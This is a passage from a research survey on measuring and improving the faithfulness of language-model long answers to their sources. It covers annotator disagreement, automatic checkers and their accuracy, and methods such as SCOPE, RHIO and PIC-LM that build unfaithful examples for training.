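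People's labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they judged from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw GPT-4o's label first. Some of that increase may come from people deferring to the model, which would make labels produced the second way look more reliable than they are.

Thakur and colleagues then gave another person 537 cases where the first judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. When the first judge had worked from scratch, the new judge chose the same label as the first judge only 31% of the time and the same label as GPT-4o 51% of the time. Two people would agree more often on ordinary cases, since these were all disputed. Across the disputed sentences, the first judges chose "no support" for 47%, while the new judge chose "full support" for 50%.

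Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages, but the human judge chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that people overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and suspect that people sometimes accepted a sentence because they already believed it.

People can agree well on how to label single claims if they have clear instructions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 43 of 49 claims. Borderline cases remained, though. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one of the annotators had accepted, which the researchers attribute to its stricter standard for overstatement.

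### Do inference and background knowledge count as support?

Two annotators could read a source and its summary carefully and still choose different labels. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they would consider the claim supported. Other readers would find no mention of the Masters in the article.

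Ding and colleagues deal with this by giving such sentences their own label. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ everything known about the world outside it, and $s$ a sentence in the summary. The symbol $\vDash$ means "logically implies". A sentence is supported if $D \vDash s$. It is *out-dependent* if the document alone doesn't imply it, but the document and outside knowledge together do:

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad (E \cup D) \vDash s$$

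They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, with these results:

| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document implies the sentence and states everything in it | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The document implies the sentence without stating all of it | 13% |
| Out-dependent | The sentence follows only with outside knowledge | 9% |
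| Fabricated | The sentence doesn't follow even with outside knowledge | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | About 3% |

The remaining sentences either stated no facts or had more than one reasonable reading.

By these definitions, the year 2016 in the summary of the London mayoral article is out-dependent, because anyone can look up when that election took place. "Amoxicillin" in the patient summary is fabricated, because outside knowledge makes it likely but can't confirm it.

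The way uncertain cases are counted can change the error rate substantially. Ding and colleagues labelled 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful and another 16% either out-dependent (reliant on outside knowledge) or ambiguous. A developer would report an error rate of 6% if they accepted the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, and 22% if they counted them as errors.

Giving outside knowledge its own label leaves open how much of it is acceptable. The annotators could use anything they found in a reliable online source, so the label covers both the meaning of a green jacket and the fact that the Booker Prize's 46th year was 2014. Many readers would want a summary to include the first kind of knowledge but not the second.

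Other researchers use different rules for what counts as faithful. Krishna and colleagues accept a statement that the source "heavily implied", which is a looser standard than logical implication. Subbiah and colleagues told annotators to ignore commentary, such as a closing sentence about what a story says about friendship. Under the rules that Dziri and colleagues used for dialogue, an opinion counts as a hallucination if the speaker's text doesn't contain it. Each rule suits its task, but labels made under one can be wrong under another.

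### Can labels from one domain serve another?

Duong and colleagues also warn that human labels "might not transfer to other domains". They don't test this, and the evidence is mixed. Dziri and colleagues found that models trained on the edited Wizard of Wikipedia conversations also became more faithful on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, without training on either. But all three are chat datasets based on short texts, so this is a fairly easy test.

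Quality checks are harder to carry over to a technical field. In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 13 papers noted that long summaries need expert annotators, especially in fields such as biomedicine. The freelancers who checked biomedical summaries had experience with biomedical papers, while those who checked stories had backgrounds in English, creative writing or education, and neither group could easily have done the other's work. The rules may not transfer either, since a ban on opinions that works for an encyclopedia chatbot would not suit a film review.

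### What a workable standard would have to specify

Different uses need different rules about background knowledge, so a single definition of a good long answer is unlikely. A standard could instead require anyone who publishes training data to state and justify a set of choices:

- *Which text counts as the context.* This includes whether an annotator must read every cited passage or only the first, and whether a model may describe itself.
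- *Where support ends.* Statements that need inference or outside knowledge should have their own labels, so that later users can accept or reject them.
- *What people judge, and how the judgements combine.* Labels for individual claims allow a developer to apply a strict rule or a lenient one later. A single label for the whole answer doesn't.
- *What to do when the context is insufficient.* The example might contain a partial answer or an admission of ignorance, or the developer might remove it.
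- *What the answer must include.* Without some test of coverage, a copied opening sentence would pass.
- *How many errors the check misses.* Agreement between annotators can't show this. A second group using a different method would have to recheck a sample.

The edited Wizard of Wikipedia conversations come closest to meeting these requirements, with written rules for both support and missing information. They fall short mainly on the last item. The 94.4% figure comes from a majority vote among three new crowdworkers, which can't reveal errors that most of them overlook. They probably overlooked few with a source text of about 27 tokens, but the same procedure could miss many more with a source of 5,000 words.

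## Can automatic checkers replace human labels?

Labelling long answers by hand is slow and expensive, and people miss errors. A small automatic checker can check thousands of claims for less than a dollar. Checkers find many of the errors in a large dataset, but they get too many individual claims wrong to replace human labels altogether.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

Suppose a model writes that the pneumonia patient "has a persistent cough, has pneumonia and takes amoxicillin". The table gives his treatment only as "Antibiotics". A typical checker takes four steps:

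1. *Split the answer.* This sentence makes three claims, about the cough, the pneumonia and the drug. Some checkers skip this step and judge whole sentences.
2. *Find the relevant context.* The patient's row is short enough to read in full. Many checkers cut a longer document into chunks and compare each claim with every chunk.
3. *Predict support.* A model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a threshold, usually 0.5, counts as support.
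4. *Combine the results* into a score for the answer.

With invented scores, the third step might produce this:

| Claim | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He has a persistent cough | 0.98 | Supported |
| He has pneumonia | 0.97 | Supported |
| He takes amoxicillin | 0.30 | Unsupported |

Two of the three claims pass, so the average verdict is 0.67. The average of the raw scores is 0.75. If every claim must pass, the answer gets 0. A developer who keeps all answers averaging above 0.5 would therefore train on this answer, including the invented drug. A single bad claim lowers the average even less in a long answer. If one claim in 20 fails, the average verdict is still 0.95.

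The stricter rule depends on the checker getting every verdict right. If the checker had scored the amoxicillin claim 0.6, perhaps because doctors often prescribe the drug for pneumonia, the answer would have passed under either rule.

### Questions, entailment and small trained checkers

Some early checkers tested a summary by asking questions about it. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) hides a name or phrase in a summary sentence and has one model write a question whose answer is the hidden words. A second model answers the question from the source document, and a program counts how many words its answer shares with the hidden ones.

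In one example, the summary says that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. The answer to "Who could return along with Reid?" is Marney in the summary but Ross Wallace in the article, and this mismatch reveals the error.

FEQA's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.32 on CNN/DM and 0.26 on XSum, where 1 is perfect. These correlations were weak, though higher than those of the alternatives Durmus and colleagues tried. The answering model behaved correctly on 78% of the questions they examined, and it made more mistakes on long articles. The method also inherits a problem from exact match, in that it penalizes "Donald Trump" when the summary has "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

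*Entailment models* predict directly, without the questions, whether one text implies another. Shared vocabulary easily misled early models. One gave a 73% probability of entailment to a summary saying that inspectors had rated a Wrexham hospital ward "inadequate". The source sentence said only that staff were under pressure while ambulances waited outside.

AlignScore (2023) is a later checker of this type, trained on data from seven language tasks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore cuts the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk. It keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores, so well-supported sentences can offset unsupported ones.

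An error can also be hard to detect when the rest of the sentence is correct. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary saying that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert disagrees only about labour and accepts that airlines can't control the weather, so the source supports three of the sentence's four claims.

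MiniCheck uses synthetic examples to train a small model to catch such errors. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows only from both together. GPT-4 then writes one document that contains all the sentences and supports the claim, and another that omits one sentence and usually doesn't support it. A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes sentences from them. As with entity substitution, the labels come mostly from how the examples are built, although GPT-4 also checks some of them.

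The best of the resulting models has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 existing entailment examples. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with this model and $107 with GPT-4. The difference matters because one long answer needs many checks. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* says that verifying an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost over ten times as much as writing it.

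### Large models as judges

A large model can act as a checker given only a written prompt. FACTS Grounding, the Google benchmark for long answers, works this way. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested seven prompts on three judge models and kept the best prompt for each model.

One of the chosen prompts has the judge label each sentence of a response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support. In the prompt's example, the only context is that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Apples are red" is therefore supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, a claim that bananas are cheaper than apples is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

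Each judge's score for a model is the share of its responses in which every claim that needs support has it. The benchmark then averages the judges' scores.

The judges also check whether the response does what the user asked. Otherwise a model asked for the pros and cons of wind power could score well by saying only that wind power is clean but "has some challenges too". In the original version, a response failed this test only if all three judges rejected it, and the test lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

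The checkers caught far more ungrounded responses with the sentence-by-sentence prompt. When asked for one verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded responses in a human-labelled test, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95%. With the sentence-by-sentence prompt, GPT-4o passed 32% and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%. But GPT-4o also rejected more of the grounded responses, 17% instead of 1%.

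*MiniCheck* found much less benefit from splitting single sentences into facts. This raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered the best small checker's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Splitting a page into sentences evidently helps more than splitting a sentence into facts.

For the current version of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and revised the prompt. They tested the new judges on 320 responses. Their published percentages imply the following counts:

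| Judge | Responses flagged | Flagged correctly | Ungrounded responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 115 | 46 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 33 | 35 |

Human annotators found 68 of the responses ungrounded. Both judges flagged more, and most of their flags were wrong. On average, the judges passed about 70% of the responses, while the annotators passed 79%. If the same pattern holds on the FACTS Grounding benchmark, models may be more faithful than their scores suggest, though these pass rates don't show which responses the judges got wrong.

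### How accurate are the best checkers?

A judge that passed all 320 responses would have agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, more often than either GPT-5 (72%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%). Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor measure when most answers are good. Researchers usually report *balanced accuracy* instead:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims passed}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims caught}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

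A checker that passes everything scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random. By this measure, GPT-5 scored about 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 66%.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse results. Experts labeled 660 summaries by ten language models, and no checker scored above 58%. GPT-4o scored 56%. Scores were near 50% partly because of how the summaries were chosen. Most were ones on which popular checkers disagreed, and when two checkers disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, since MiniCheck's models played no part in it and also scored between 50% and 55%. These results show that checkers had trouble with hard cases, but they don't show that checkers were close to useless on ordinary summaries.

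The MiniCheck paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that now combines 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, answers to questions and other claims. In 2024, when the benchmark had ten datasets, the best MiniCheck model scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% and ahead of AlignScore's 70.4%.

The newest results are in *GauntletScore* (2026), by Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells the checker it describes. GauntletScore sends several models questions about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. In November 2026 it scored 79.5%, level with the best single model on the leaderboard, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max.

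On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, about three points above GPT-4's average in 2024. This is slow progress for a period in which language models improved greatly at most other tasks. On ExpertQA, one of the ten, the leading systems score 59% to 61%, and GPT-4 had already scored 59%.

A checker's measured accuracy also depends very much on the test set. In *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-4o has a balanced accuracy of 90% on the paper's own test set and 77% on another, FRANK. A developer therefore can't assume that a published score will hold for a new kind of document.

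### Errors in the answer key

Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four large models judged each example, and when a model disagreed with the human label, automatic judges assessed its reasoning. The researchers then reviewed the 344 examples where the judges had found that reasoning sound. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749 examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%).

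One ambiguous case, like the golfer's green jacket, depends on outside knowledge, in this case that "Red Devils" and "United" can both mean Manchester United. Other cases involve rounding, vague wording or incomplete information.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of nine checkers. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind several larger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, and its score rose from 76 to 86. (The score is macro F1, which gives the two labels equal weight.)

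That rise probably exaggerates how good the checkers are. The review covered only examples where a model had disagreed with the human label, so every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict. If the models and annotators all missed the same error, the wrong label stayed. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full test sets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

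Still, the labelling errors were concentrated in data that affects the leaderboard ranking. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, 47 items were labelled unsupported before the review and 21 afterwards. GauntletScore ranks above nimble-v4-max because of this dataset, where it scored 76.5% and nimble-v4-max scored 67.6%. Across the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max is ahead by about 0.8 points. The full AggreFact-CNN test has only 57 unsupported items, so a few wrong labels could change which system comes first.

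### Equal scores, different errors

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared two checkers with similar balanced accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo (76.2%) and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (77.4%). In 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. Filtering the same data with one checker instead of the other could therefore delete quite different sentences.

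The checkers also differed in strictness, and the difference varied by dataset. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points for one model. When Godbole and Jia counted summaries with at least one unsupported claim, the largest underestimate was 29.8 points. Two of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the error rates on the same data.

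All five checkers in the study relied heavily on whether a claim shared wording with the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their phrasing from the source. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words. A training filter with this bias removes good paraphrases and keeps subtle errors in copied text, such as the ultrasound advice that gave the wrong weeks for "the best pictures".

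### Most flags can be wrong

If unsupported claims are rare, a checker that looks accurate can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. It would flag 400 unsupported claims and 475 supported ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

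| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported claims | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All claims | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 875 flags (about 46%) are correct, even though the checker's balanced accuracy is 87.5%. Good claims outnumber bad ones 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the good claims produces 475 flags, more than the 400 produced by catching 80% of the bad ones.

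Something similar happens in LLM-AggreFact's portion of RAGTruth, a real dataset where about 8% of the claims are unsupported. GauntletScore catches 91% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 15% of the supported ones, so only about a third of its flags are correct. One of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, has a lower balanced accuracy (85.8%, compared with GauntletScore's 87.8%), but nearly half of its flags are correct because it flags fewer supported claims. The checker with the highest balanced accuracy, the leaderboard's measure, therefore isn't necessarily the best filter.

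Filtering still helps. In the invented example, deleting every flagged claim reduces the share of unsupported claims from 5% to 1.1%, but also removes 475 supported ones. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss.

Filtering discards much more data if one flag removes a whole answer. Suppose each answer has 20 claims, with the same error rates and independent errors. Filtering raises the share of fully faithful answers from 36% to 80%, but discards 84% of the dataset. It also keeps short answers more often. A fully faithful answer has a 77% chance of passing if it has five claims, but only a 36% chance if it has 20.

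### Long sources and scattered evidence

Splitting an answer into statements can remove information that a checker needs. The sentence "This is not considered overpopulation" makes no sense without what "this" refers to. Before their review, Seo and colleagues used a language model to discard statements that were unclear on their own, which removed about 42% of the examples.

MiniCheck tried to fix the problem by having GPT-4 rewrite sentences to stand alone. The rewriting didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because a checker can often guess from the source what a pronoun refers to. The paper predicts that rewriting will matter more as answers become more complex.

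Splitting the source causes a different problem, because the evidence for a claim may be spread across chunks. Suppose page 2 of a report says that a trial enrolled 40 patients, and page 30 says that half of them received the drug. A summary correctly says that 20 patients received it. A checker that reads one chunk at a time will find no single chunk that supports this claim.

Godbole and Jia tested this by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on full documents and on 500-token chunks. They looked at claims whose wording matched the full document better than any single chunk, a sign that the evidence was spread out. In 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction were consistently below 5%. Filtering data with a chunked checker would therefore remove some of the best examples of combining information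 from a long document.

Even a checker given all the evidence may fail to connect it. Seo and colleagues compared checkers on ordinary claims (LLM-AggreFact), claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles (Hover), and claims about complex material such as financial tables (CoverBench). They gave the large model o1 nine worked examples in its prompt. They also trained a small checker, ClearCheck, on synthetic claims that require multi-step reasoning. The scores are macro F1 on the corrected labels.

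| Checker | LLM-AggreFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with worked examples | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck nearly matches o1 on ordinary claims but is about 16 points behind on CoverBench. ClearCheck closes some of that gap, so part of it comes from the training data rather than the model's size. Developers have a strong financial reason to use small checkers, especially during reinforcement learning, which can require millions of verdicts. As a result, they may be using small checkers on the claims these models judge least accurately.

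### Training and testing with the same checker

In the example with 10,000 claims, 100 unsupported claims survive the filter. If the developer measures the filtered data with the same checker, the checker will find none of them, because it has already passed every remaining claim. The measured error rate will be zero even though the true rate is 1.1%.

A model trained on examples filtered by an automatic checker can learn the errors that the checker misses. For example, if the checker accepts a specific drug whenever the source mentions a treatment of that type, the filtered examples will teach the model to name drugs that the source doesn't mention. The same checker will then score those answers as faithful. Reinforcement learning strengthens this effect because it rewards the model for any error the checker accepts.

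Large models also tend to give higher scores to their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that the FACTS Grounding judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs, so the benchmark uses judges from more than one company.

Evaluating with a different checker exposes some of these errors, because checkers often flag different claims. But it can't expose errors that both checkers miss, and all five checkers that Godbole and Jia tested were biased towards copied wording. They advise having people check a sample of verdicts whenever a developer uses a checker on a new kind of text or a new model. A labelled sample also lets the developer adjust the checker's threshold so that its estimated error rate is closer to the rate people find.

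## Can examples of unfaithful text be made without human labels?

A developer who can't reliably find the unfaithful answers in a dataset can produce some on purpose. Interfering with a model while it writes, for instance by hiding the source, usually makes its answer less faithful than a normal one. The developer then knows which of the two is probably worse without anyone having to read them. Entity substitution labels short answers in a similar way.

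Three methods create unfaithful long answers without human labels. SCOPE mixes in words from a model that can't see the source, RHIO disables the parts of a model that copy from the source, and PIC-LM removes facts from the source.

A useful bad example must be as fluent as the model's normal writing and mostly consistent with the source, but contain something unsupported. If it were gibberish, the model would only learn to avoid gibberish. The model's own mistakes are the obvious candidates, but Duong and colleagues point out that developers can't detect them well automatically.

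### SCOPE: words from a model that can't see the source

SCOPE needs a dataset for one task, such as tables paired with sentences that describe them. Duong and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the data. For each source in the other half, they then write a bad answer with two models at once. The fine-tuned model sees the source. The original pretrained model sees only the text written so far, and continues it with whatever would usually come next. Before each token, a random draw decides which model supplies it:

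$$y_t^- \sim (1-\alpha_t)\, p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t}^-) + \alpha_t\, p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-)$$

Here $c$ is the source, $y_{<t}^-$ is the bad answer so far, and $y_t^-$ is its next token. The switch $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The *noise level* $\alpha$ is therefore the average share of tokens that come from the model without the source. (It has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in context-aware decoding.)

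Suppose a bad answer about the pneumonia patient has reached "He has pneumonia and takes". With invented probabilities and a noise level of 0.5, the next word might be:

| Next word | Fine-tuned model, with the table | Pretrained model, without it | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotics | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| amoxicillin | 8% | 50% | 29% |
| vitamins | 2% | 20% | 11% |

If the draw produces "amoxicillin", both models continue from that word, so the rest of the sentence will probably fit it.

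In the last stage, DPO trains the fine-tuned model on preference pairs, with the dataset's reference answer as the better answer and the mixed answer as the worse one. Reserving half the data for this stage lowers the fine-tuned model's score only slightly. On XSum, Llama-2-7B scored 56.2 after fine-tuning on half the examples and 56.4 on all of them.

### Choosing the noise level

The results depend heavily on the noise level. When it is low, the bad answer is close to what the fine-tuned model would have written. DPO can then reduce its loss by making both answers less probable, and the model starts to repeat itself. When the noise level is high, the bad answer is so unrelated to the source that the model can tell the two apart without learning much, and its scores return to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

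Duong and colleagues got the best results with noise levels between 0.4 and 0.6. For each dataset and model, they picked the level in that range that gave the highest faithfulness score on held-out examples. For Llama-2-7B, this was 0.5 on five of the seven datasets.

### What SCOPE achieved

The table gives test scores for Llama-2-7B. The comparison model was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the full dataset, so both approaches used the same number of reference answers. The score for the four table tasks comes from an entailment model that tests whether the input table supports the text and whether the text covers the table's facts. The score for the three summarization tasks comes from AlignScore.

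| Dataset | What the model writes | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with context-aware decoding | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | Sentences about Wikipedia tables | 46.4 | 46.3 | 51.9 |
| E2E | Restaurant descriptions | 92.6 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| FeTaQA | Answers to questions about tables | 39.1 | 39.7 | 43.0 |
| WebNLG | Text from sets of linked facts | 79.4 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| SAMSum | Summaries of chats | 80.7 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
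| XSum | Summaries of news articles | 56.3 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| PubMed | Summaries of medical papers | 46.9 | 52.7 | 58.2 |

SCOPE improved the score on every dataset, by 2 to 11 points. With Llama-2-13B and Mistral 7B included, it improved 20 of 21 scores. The exception was the 13B model on E2E, which lost almost two points. Context-aware decoding and the three other methods that Duong and colleagues tried hardly helped with tables.

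One reason for caution is that they used the same scores to choose the noise level and to report the results, which favours text that those checkers score highly. Scores from other checkers also rose substantially, though. The FactCC score, which they didn't use to choose the settings, rose from 74.6 to 89.1 on XSum and from 35.8 to 58.6 on PubMed.

Five annotators also favored SCOPE when they compared 125 pairs of sentences about ToTTo tables. They judged SCOPE's sentence more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%, and called the other 44.8% ties. Annotators had to call a tie whenever both sentences had a fault, so these figures don't show how often SCOPE's sentences were fully faithful.

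One example from SAMSum shows the sort of error that SCOPE can prevent. In a group chat, Aaliyah says she is at the university and Camille says she is ill. The ordinary model's summary put all three friends at the university. SCOPE's summary put Aaliyah there and reported Camille was sick.

### RHIO: disabling the heads that copy

A language model's attention mechanism has many parallel units called *heads*. Researchers have found that a small number of them, called *retrieval heads*, do much of the copying from the context into the answer. Huang, Feng and colleagues disable these heads to make a model write unfaithful answers even though the source is still in its prompt.

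They first ran a pilot study on CLAPNQ, a set of questions with long answers. They used an existing detection method to find each model's retrieval heads, then set the attention weights of the top 100 to zero. As a control, they disabled 100 random non-retrieval heads. The table shows the average faithfulness of the answers, as scored by MiniCheck.

| Model | All heads working | 100 retrieval heads disabled | 100 other heads disabled |
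|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

The control matters because disabling any 100 heads might have damaged the model's writing in general. Disabling the other heads made little difference to faithfulness, so the drop in faithfulness seems to come specifically from losing access to the source.

The training data came from 5,677 questions with retrieved documents. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the good answers, and the model to be trained wrote the bad ones with its top 100 retrieval heads disabled. As with SCOPE's noise level, a moderate setting worked best. Disabling 100 heads produced better training data than disabling 50, but disabling 150 made it worse, perhaps because the bad answers became less coherent.

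### One model, two modes

SCOPE trains a model to prefer one answer over another. RHIO instead trains it to write both kinds of answer on request, using two special markers called *control tokens*. One marker goes before every good answer and the other before every bad one. For a question $x$, a context $c$, a good answer $y^+$ and a bad answer $y^-$, training reduces

$$-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid m^+, x, c) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid m^-, x, c)$$

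where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the markers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on twice as many examples. The model imitates bad answers as well as good ones, but only after the marker for bad ones. To separate the two modes, it has to pick up on whatever distinguishes them, and faithfulness is the main difference.

When someone uses the model, RHIO runs it in both modes at each step and pushes the good mode's prediction away from the bad mode's:

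$$z(w) = (1+\alpha)\, z^+(w) - \alpha\, z^-(w)$$

Here $z^+(w)$ and $z^-(w)$ are the logits of token $w$ after the good and bad markers, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Unlike in context-aware decoding, both predictions are conditioned on the context, but the one after the bad marker comes from a mode trained to misuse it.

Suppose the good mode gives "antibiotics" 55% and "amoxicillin" 45%, while the bad mode gives them 20% and 80%. Combining the two modes raises "antibiotics" modestly, from 55% to about 63%. Huang and colleagues found that larger adjustments made answers less faithful.

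### RHIO's results on GroundBench

To test RHIO, Huang and colleagues combined five existing sets of questions into *GroundBench*. They chose or filtered the questions so that the supplied documents contain enough information for a good answer. A model therefore doesn't need to fill gaps from memory, unlike in the question about Russian and British Blue cats, where the documents were incomplete. The score is the share of sentences that MiniCheck accepts, averaged over the five sets.

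| Training and decoding | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Good and bad answers with markers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| The same, with contrastive decoding (full RHIO) | 82.4 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest commercial models, scored 82.3, so a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters matched it. Huang and colleagues describe the 7B model's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning as 12.84%, a relative figure that corresponds to 9.4 points. About three quarters of this gain came from training on the bad answers and the rest from decoding, which requires a second run of the model for every token.

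Two annotators checked 200 answers from four systems. They judged 87.5% of the statements from RHIO's 13B model fully supported, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o and 76.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. With so few answers, the one-point lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence that RHIO's model is more faithful, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning agrees with MiniCheck's scores.

The evidence on coverage is mixed. The annotators rated RHIO's answers more complete than those from ordinary fine-tuning (3.8 out of 5 against 3.2), though less complete than GPT-4o's (4.2). But on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the 7B model's answers contained 42.1% of the claims in the human-written answers with RHIO, compared with 47.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

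### PIC-LM: the same answer, right and wrong

SCOPE and RHIO both impair the model that generates the text. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model intact and changes its input. The paper's model, PIC-LM, receives a list of short claims as context and must add no others. In the *full* version of the task, the answer must include every claim on the list. In the *partial* version, the model may choose the relevant ones, as it would for a summary.

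Suppose the list has four claims: the patient is 45, has a cough, has pneumonia and takes antibiotics. An answer that covers all four is correct. A program then deletes the claim about antibiotics, and the model writes a new answer from the three that remain. Which answer is better depends on the list:

| Input | Answer that mentions antibiotics | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All four claims | Better | Worse, because it omits the treatment |
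| Three claims, without the antibiotics | Worse, because the treatment has no support | Better |

So each example can produce two preference pairs, one that penalizes omission and one that penalizes unsupported additions. Neither answer in a pair needs to be badly written. A model can't learn from these pairs that faithful answers have a certain style, because the same text can be the better answer with one list and the worse answer with another.

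One pair of answers in the training data responds to the question of why Diana became a princess. The listed claims mention her wedding to "The Prince of Wales" but never give his name. The better answer gives the date and place of the wedding. The worse one says that she married Charles, which is true but not supported by any of the claims.

He and colleagues start from Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tune it on 4,407 examples in this format, then delete claims at random and apply a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. They use only one of the two possible pairs from each example. An answer written from a reduced list may no longer do what the user asked, and they didn't want to train the model towards such answers. To choose, they compute

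$$s = \sigma(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{reduced}})$$

where $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{reduced}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token that an ordinary model gives to the end of each answer when it sees only the instruction. If $s$ is above a threshold (0.5 for full tasks and 0.3 for partial ones), the original answer becomes the better one, with the full list as input. Otherwise the new answer does, with the reduced list.

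This step made little difference to faithfulness. Choosing at random gave an average score of 90.3 on the full tasks, compared with 91.0 at the chosen threshold, and slightly worse instruction following. Always preferring the original answer gave 88.5, and always preferring the new one gave 85.9, so having both kinds of pair seems to help.

### Scores on PIC-Bench

*PIC-Bench* has about 1,200 examples from eight tasks, six full and two partial. GPT-4o mini extracts the claims from each answer and compares them with the input list. *Precision* is the share of the answer's claims that the list supports, and *recall* is the share of the list's claims that the answer includes. The score for full tasks combines them:

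$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Partial tasks use precision alone. "Perfect" in the table means the share of answers that scored 100%.

| Model | Full tasks: F1 | Full tasks: perfect | Partial tasks: precision | Partial tasks: perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 36.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 81.9 | 11.7 | 87.6 | 57.8 |
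| PIC-LM (after preference training too) | 91.0 | 28.0 | 93.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5 | 13.1 | 74.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 67.7 |

PIC-LM's F1 score rose from 69.1 to 91.0, level with GPT-4o. Its score rose most, from 23.7 to 81.0, on biographies that conflict with what a model knows, such as one that presents Oscar Wilde as the discoverer of quantum mechanics. It improved this much even though He et al. did not deliberately train it on false facts.

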